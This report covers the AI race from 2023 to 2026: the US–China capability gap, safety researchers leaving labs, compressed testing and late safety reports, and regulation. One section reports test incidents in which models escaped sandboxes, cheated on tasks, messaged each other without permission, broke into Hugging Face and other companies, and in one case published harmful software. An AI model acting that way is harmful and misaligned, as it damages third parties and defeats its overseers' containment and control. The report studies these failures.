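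Because the American labs are so close in capability, the debate about usable leads has mostly moved to the gap between the United States and China. Epoch AI measures this gap as the time since the best American model was no better than the current best Chinese one. The gap therefore grows by a day every day until a stronger Chinese model comes out. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which had been released 14 months earlier. Epoch similarly measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers.

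A more recent figure for the American lead over China, six months, comes from the comments on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, and an American model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had first exceeded its score on Epoch's index on 23 April.

| Comparison on Epoch's index | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
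| Kimi K3.1 Pro behind GPT-5.5 Pro | October 2026 | 6 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |

The gap with China shrank a great deal after GPT-4 but has since stayed at around half a year, and the gap between open and closed models grew slightly, so these figures don't show the lead steadily collapsing. The four-month figure also tends to understate how far behind open models are, because an open model counts as having caught up whenever the difference could plausibly be noise. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

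Other measures make the race look closer. The Stanford AI Index for 2026 put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). The index counted 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China. A small difference in score can still mean a lag of several months if the last few points take months to gain.

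The sharpest disagreement was over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Kimi K3 then beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a comparison of front-end coding. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute as saying that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind.

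Kimi K3 did less well on broader tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that, on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12. In preliminary cybersecurity tests, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI (2026), found it significantly weaker than the newest leading models. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that it was at least four months behind overall, and his median guess was six. His estimate seems more credible than a gap of a few weeks, particularly since the October measurement also gave six months.

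Mowshowitz added that the months were "denser" than before because progress had sped up. A six-month lead in 2026 may therefore mean a larger gap in capability than it did in 2023. This helps a lab that wants to use its best model for safety research, but if the lab keeps building at full speed, it also has more new dangers to deal with each month.

### How people read DeepSeek's release

The Chinese company DeepSeek had caused a similar shock on 20 January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. Few people outside the field had heard of the company, and the news wiped about $1 trillion off American technology stocks, as Gul recalls. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek trained R1 with about a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4, and R1 was much better. xAI used nearly 90 times as much computing power for Grok 3, released a month later, as DeepSeek did for R1.

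Some people concluded that export controls on advanced chips could not protect an American lead, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the controls had become more important. He said that costs had been falling quickly everywhere and that DeepSeek's V3, the model R1 was built on, was close to American models seven to ten months older. Altman called it invigorating to have a new competitor and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

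Altman's response is the more worrying one for the plan to spend a lead on safety, because when a rival came closer, the leading lab announced that it would go faster. R1 was also open-weight, so nobody could withdraw it later if it turned out to be dangerous. China was still behind the United States after the release. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

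### Whether a larger lead is hidden

Public scores may understate how far ahead the American labs are. Epoch notes that these labs don't always release their most capable models, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. But Chinese developers have unreleased models too, and Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model*, warned that outsiders have little idea what those models can do. A hidden lead is also difficult to plan around, since each lab knows only its own secrets. And a hidden American lead over China doesn't put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI or Google, which also have unreleased models.

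Computing power is a better candidate. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Larger companies show a similar difference. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the $650 billion that four American companies plan to spend in one year.

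Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. More computing power allows more experiments and more AI researchers, but doubling either doesn't double the speed of research. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power gives about 1.9 times the speed, roughly the square root. An American lab could therefore match its Chinese rival's research speed with a fraction of its computers and use the rest for safety and security.

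A lab that is six months ahead uses up its lead if it stops work for six months, but a lab with more computers can divert some of them to safety every month for as long as the advantage lasts. Parrack also thinks a steadier pace may delay a lab less than it seems to, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

Parrack calls the advantage in computing power a multiyear lead, but it may be shorter. Shulman had warned Karnofsky that if effective computing power (which includes the benefit of better algorithms) grows fourfold a year, a rival with a sixteenth of the resources needs only two years to become equally dangerous. By the same arithmetic, a ninefold advantage lasts

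$$\frac{\ln 9}{\ln 4} \approx 1.6 \text{ years,}$$

or about 19 months, and a single lab's 3.5-fold advantage lasts about 11. Faster growth would shorten both, and slower growth would lengthen them.

Parrack accepts that a rival could still wipe out much of the American lead overnight by stealing weights or research secrets, or by distilling American models. In July 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese companies were quickly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). To the extent this is true, a lab can't build a secure lead just by going faster, because some of its progress passes to its rivals.

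For the same reason, American labs may be able to slow down for longer than the size of their lead suggests. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers can do with their own talent, data and chips from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that if American labs slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and less worth stealing. If half of China's progress depended on American models, for example, a six-month lead would last about a year after American labs stopped advancing, though nobody has a good estimate of the real share.

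Events in November 2026 suggest that American measures can slow Chinese AI developers considerably. Z.AI missed the planned release date of its next flagship model partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computers abroad, which a new US rule restricts. These accounts come from unnamed people, and both companies may adapt. Z.AI had just released a smaller model that it said performed as well as models three or four times the size.

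The gap with China may therefore be large enough for a short slowdown. Abu Baker argues that a pause of about a month would not risk the American lead, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could begin one without an international agreement. But they would have to pause together, which the original plan never required. If only one of them slowed, the other two would move ahead of it, and the United States would have used none of its lead over China for safety.

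## Departures of safety staff, 2023–2026

Safety staff can judge how careful their lab is much better than outsiders can. In 2024 many of OpenAI's safety staff left, and several said publicly that they no longer trusted the company.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He now expected general AI much sooner than before, and he put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He also said that Google had acted very responsibly. Most of the people who left OpenAI over the next two years did not say the same of their employer.

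### The board crisis and the Superalignment team

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI fired Altman for not being "consistently candid". Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a board member, led the move, according to Fortune (2024). Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

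Several of those directors cared about catastrophic risk, so many people saw the episode as a fight over safety. OpenAI denied this, announcing in March 2024 that an outside law firm had found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker article, the investigation produced no written report, so outsiders can't check that finding.

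Sutskever also led the Superalignment team with the alignment researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to align systems smarter than people, and pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about half a dozen people familiar with the work who said the team never got it. According to Quartz, the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

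The 20% and 2% figures may not have the same base. A fifth of the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023 would be a much smaller share of what it had a year later, and the company had given itself until 2027 to deliver it. The refused requests are therefore better evidence of a broken promise than the gap between the two figures. OpenAI closed the team after ten months, so the team could not receive the rest.

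Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left within days of each other in May 2024. Sutskever said he was confident that the company's AGI would be safe and would benefit people. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities until they reached a "breaking point", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He also called security, monitoring, alignment and related problems "quite hard to get right" and doubted that OpenAI was on course to solve them (Axios, 2024, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*).

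Altman thanked Leike and agreed that the company had more to do, according to Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*. Later that month OpenAI set up a board committee on safety and security. Altman was a member at first but had left by September.

### Speaking after leaving

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. The company asked them to sign exit papers promising never to criticise it, and anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, gave up equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth rather than sign. When the terms became public in May, Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about them, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. The company then released most former staff from the agreements. The silence of people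 who left before then is therefore poor evidence that they were content.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not to punish people who go public when other channels have failed. Six signed anonymously. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and that it welcomed debate.

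Kokotajlo said he left because he had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI" (quoted in Salib, 2024, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*). William Saunders, who had left the Superalignment team in February, told a Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith in the company to make responsible decisions about AGI.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for AGI, but that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He complained of limits on what he could publish and thought he could be "more effective externally", according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. OpenAI disbanded his team. Futurism reported that his colleague Rosie Campbell resigned soon afterwards, citing his departure and the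 loss of the team, and told colleagues she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year".

Richard Ngo, another governance researcher, left in November. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left around the same time and explained why in January 2025. His reasoning was very close to the race models, and he blamed the race at least as much as his old employer. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment, and that even a lab that wanted to be responsible might have to speed up because others were cutting corners.

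### Exits in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tested for catastrophic capabilities, lost one head in July 2024, when the company moved Aleksander Mądry to work on reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, announced in April 2025 that he had stepped down to become an "intern" on a healthcare team. He made no complaint, and OpenAI said it had put safety governance under one internal committee. Two watchdog groups then published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of legal documents, press coverage and insider accounts that Fortune (2025) described in June. The collection made the record easier to use, but counting it alongside the original reports would count much of the same evidence twice.

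In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic and says the 'world is in peril'* reported that he meant a whole set of connected crises and that he planned to write poetry. According to heise online's *AI security expert resigns from Anthropic, says the world is in danger*, the crises included biological weapons as well as AI. He also criticized Anthropic, though vaguely, mentioning pressure there to set aside what mattered most. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, a concern that has little to do with AI takeover.

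OpenAI also dissolved its mission alignment team that month, and senior people left xAI. Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) attributed all these exits to distrust of the companies. But some of the people left quietly, and their exits don't show distrust without other evidence of their reasons.

Jacob Coxon's public resignation in September 2026 drew the most attention of any departure, although he wasn't on a safety team. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's had but were "locked in a race to get there first". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic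 researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon did not call the safety work at either lab fake, but he thought it was inadequate given the pressure on it and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's. Lichtenberg warns against taking this as a sign that Coxon was more credible, since public anger about data centres had already made the audience receptive. The replies from colleagues who were staying are more informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, said labs keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

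Hubinger agreed only in part. He believed that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. He was supporting a resignation letter that was mostly about conduct, but his own pessimism was mostly technical.

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three researchers who, it said, had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The three worked on safety, and the company accused them of sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Sinkewicz in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). A dismissal is not evidence of what the researchers thought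 of OpenAI, but it may make others there more careful about talking to outsiders.

Two days later David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced in The Atlantic that he had quit and described the company's culture as broken. He argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then fixing them "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and that the failures grow as the systems do. He wanted labs to work like nuclear plants, with layers of backup so that one mistake can't cause a disaster.

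OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). That week it had also shelved the launch of a model that failed the company's own safety tests. This is some evidence against the bleakest view of the company, because a lab that ignored its tests would have launched the model. But it doesn't answer Robinson's argument about a method that finds problems only after they appear.

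### Why people left

In January 2025, commenters on *Ten people on the inside*, a forum post by Buck Shlegeris of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disagreed about how many of the earlier departures were protests. Shlegeris had talked to many people who left labs they considered too incautious, but he wouldn't usually say they had left in protest. He said most had found the labs very unpleasant to work at and expected to do better research elsewhere, and most had not directly criticised their old employer. Another commenter thought only one or two people had quit to protest poor safety policies. A third counted about six who had called out OpenAI's reckless attitude to risk as they left, naming Kokotajlo, Saunders, Ngo, Adler and Brundage, and someone added Campbell.

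Ngo said that untrustworthy leadership was a significant factor in his own decision to leave OpenAI, but that bad safety policies were not. He found it hard to know which policies a lab should adopt, and thought that many of those he and other safety people had pushed for were mostly for show. He did want better security, but said that if that had been his reason for leaving, he would first have checked what security OpenAI already had and objected internally.

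Both counts can therefore be right, since one or two people may have left over particular policies while six made public criticisms when they left. The larger count matters more for institutional pessimism, because someone who distrusts a lab's leaders has reason to doubt any policy they adopt, even a good one.

Salib, a law professor, drew a much stronger conclusion from the 2024 exits. In his view, OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work on making AI safe, because it had the best models, great resources and a good position from which to raise the alarm. He argued that people who believed in the danger would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned safety. He rejected the possibility that the Superalignment team had become unnecessary, because in that case Leike and Sutskever could have moved to equally prestigious work on capabilities.

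But the people who left gave up less than Salib assumed. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks and continued the same kind of research. In June, Sutskever founded a lab, Safe Superintelligence, that added a competitor to the race. Both moves make sense for people who had lost patience with OpenAI but still thought that some lab could develop AI safely. The exits of 2024 are therefore better evidence about OpenAI than about labs in general, and Coxon's criticism of Anthropic was harder to dismiss as one company's problem.

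Ordinary turnover also accounts for some of the departures. In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had gone, and Fortune (2024) listed the cofounder John Schulman among them. Schulman had moved to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, and said that a lack of support for that work at OpenAI was not the reason. He left Anthropic six months later. AI companies constantly recruit from one another, so losing half the staff is alarming only if that is well above the rate for other technical staff, and Kokotajlo did not compare the two.

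The decisions of the many who stayed are no easier to interpret. Some presumably thought their lab was careful enough. Hubinger and Marks stayed while agreeing with much of what Coxon said. Others may have stayed because they thought they could do more good from inside.

### Whose minds changed

The people who left show the clearest changes of mind. Kokotajlo "lost trust", Saunders lost faith and Campbell was "unsettled", which implies all three had expected better. None of them said alignment had turned out to be easier than they thought. Their accounts fit the reading that researchers who were already worried about alignment also became pessimistic about institutions.

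Outsiders reported smaller changes in their views. Salib wrote that it had been possible to see the 2023 board crisis as pure corporate politics, but that the later departures "make that narrative harder to believe". When Robinson resigned, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) called him one of the most pragmatic people he knew and urged others to take notice. Matias was vouching for Robinson's judgement, but didn't say he had previously thought better of OpenAI.

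People who took jobs at OpenAI probably trusted it more than its critics did. Their disappointment is good evidence that the company fell short of what it had led its staff to expect, but weaker evidence that safety researchers as a whole changed their minds, because many of those researchers had never expected much from the company.

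## Shortened testing and late safety reports, 2024–2026

From 2024 on, complaints about the labs' conduct often concerned how long testers had with a new model or when the lab published the results. Outsiders can sometimes find out these facts, but they can't easily check whether a lab's leaders are trustworthy.

### What testers do, and why it takes time

Before releasing a model, a lab tests it for abilities that could do serious harm, and sometimes outside testers do too. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British governments' AI testing bodies, tested OpenAI's o1 for its skill in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They gave OpenAI their first findings before it released the model. For o3 and o4-mini, an internal group at OpenAI reviewed the company's own test results and decided that neither model had reached OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry,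 cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI reported this in the models' system card, the report on testing and risks that a lab publishes with a model.

Testers need time to work out whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability or that they haven't got the best out of it. For long tasks, they give the model a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and work in many steps. If the model fails because a tool broke, they have to find the fault, fix it and run the task again. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had about ten days with an early version of o1. It couldn't put a confident upper limit on the model's abilities, partly because many of the failures still looked fixable.

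METR had a similar problem with o3 in April 2025. It tested the model "in a relatively short time" with only simple scaffolds and expected more effort to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A short test is therefore more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to detect one the model doesn't have.

### From months to days at OpenAI

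OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. In July the Washington Post reported that the safety team had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before testing began. Three people said the team felt pressured to hurry, and one of them said "We basically failed at the process", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

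A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the GPT-4o tests took a week but considered that long enough (Barrett Media's *OpenAI Employees Believe Company Rushed Safety Protocol on GPT4-Omni* (2024)). A spokesman admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners (Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*).

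GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new safety framework. According to a commentary in the Sun Journal, many employees expected the model to pass but were dismayed that the company treated the process as an afterthought. They didn't think this model was dangerous, and their worry was almost entirely about how the company had acted when its safety process conflicted with its launch date.

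In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people, that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups just days to assess new models. Testers had had six months for GPT-4, and one current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times also quoted a GPT-4 tester who said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

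OpenAI told the paper that it could finish its evaluations in less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating them. When Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated framework. The claim about automation is plausible for some tests, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and repeat them for each new version. But automation helps less when testers have to work out why a model failed or how much it helps a person with a dangerous task. Six months would also be a long time to spend on a small update to a model that testers already know. The drop from months to days is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than METR's statement that it would probably have got higher scores from o3 with more work.

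### Launches without a report

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House they would test significant new models before release and publish reports on them. Over the next two years, several important products came out before their reports did.

| Product | Launch | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
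| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No system card | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the first release was experimental and a report would follow when the model became generally available. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promises it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping those promises.

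OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day. But the White House promise covered models more powerful than the best of mid-2023, such as GPT-4, so it arguably applied to GPT-4.1.

When xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report, Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the decision reckless. He thought the other leading labs' release practices also had problems, but they at least assessed safety before a launch and documented their findings. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI published no results until August.

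A lab that publishes its safety report late may still have run the tests, but outsiders can't point out gaps in them until people are already using the model. By then, the lab has much more to lose by withdrawing it.

### Scoring the labs on their promises

Individual cases may give a misleading picture because journalists tend to report the worst ones. Several groups have tried to score the labs systematically.

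In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into a detailed list of actions a company could publicly show it had taken. They scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024 against this list. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero.

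*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) also assessed companies' commitments, in this case the safety frameworks they had promised to publish under the Seoul commitments. It compared 12 frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Stelling and colleagues asked whether the policies would be good enough for an industry such as aviation or nuclear power. This was a very different standard from that of Wang and colleagues, who asked whether companies had shown that they kept their own promises.

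The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey.

| Lab | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
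| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent catastrophe from the most advanced systems. Yet every lab in the table had a better grade at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, even though complaints about testing grew during that time. Some of the rise may be due to changes in the indicators between editions. All these scorecards depend heavily on what companies disclose. A lab can improve its score by publishing more documents even while it gives its testers less time, and a lab that keeps its good security secret may get no credit for it.

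### Models that entered real systems during tests

In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills, with some of their usual safeguards off, escaped from their sealed test environment. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI.

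OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The technical part of its explanation was that the models were trying to cheat on their tasks, and that training had rewarded some similar cheating. The models also persisted with tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks on the test, and 93% of the tasks that the escaped models discussed with one another were among those 198.

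In late May, about six weeks before the models broke into Hugging Face, one OpenAI team had noticed models exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how significant this was, and OpenAI resumed the tests after making repairs.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Six days later, on 30 July, it published them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had been playing a hacking game against made-up companies. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular. Anthropic judged the incidents closer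 to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the game.

In September Anthropic withdrew much of that judgement after finding a fourth case that its first search had missed and studying the original three more closely. It now blamed the models' biased reasoning, in which Claude explained away evidence that the systems were real, and their recklessness in pursuing the task. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems installed. When researchers reran the episode with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

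In a simulated version of the episode, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic said it had been wrong to rely so heavily on Claude's own account of what it believed, and admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It still thought that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The incidents required both inadequate isolation and a model that did not stop on its own.

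Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems. According to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Fortune, 2026), Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular and promised to publish a full account. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) notes that the models at Meta and Anthropic got online through such errors, whereas OpenAI's found their own way out.

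Google was slower to disclose its incidents. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May and stopped once it identified the systems as real. Irregular said it had told the labs concerned in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. It said it had contacted the affected organisations and worked with its contractor on changes to the testing.

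### Evaluators inside the labs

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a longer test just before launch would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the trouble had started much earlier in development. Outside testers had often seen only the finished model shortly before its release, but they also need to know how a lab uses its models internally and how it reacts to worrying behaviour. Apollo wanted outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

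Anthropic began providing something close to this in the autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had given METR staff employee-like access because it could not publish all the information behind its safety decisions. The six-member team had company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive details but can't veto its conclusions.

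METR had less freedom when it wrote the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing from the review.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic without payment and concluded that its models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said that the information could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable fear in a race, but the redactions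 leave readers dependent on METR's judgement. The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, though, because METR had far more confidential information to write about than in its previous report.

The new terms did allow METR to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

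OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The projects are also limited in scope. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.

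In September Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but judged that the company had not kept Altman's promise. Apollo obtained the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, so readers of its reports should be able to learn what OpenAI didn't let it see.

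## Governments turn to competitiveness in 2025, and partly back in 2026

METR and Apollo can work inside the labs only because the labs let them in. A law could require labs to give this access, and in 2023 safety researchers had some reason to expect such laws. Governments dropped much of this agenda in 2025. They resumed part of it in 2026, after AI models had broken into real companies' systems, but mostly through voluntary agreements.

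### Hopes of binding rules

Labs made their first safety promises as a stopgap. The companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 intended to keep them "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Two months earlier, Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models.

President Joe Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 30 October 2023. It imposed the first federal duty on AI developers. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than any known model had needed, had to tell the government about the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. The order gave officials no power to stop a model's release.

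That same week, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, declared that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test models. Labs could refuse the tests, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to new models before release.

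California came closest to passing an enforceable law. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and let the state's attorney general sue violators. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest models, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security.

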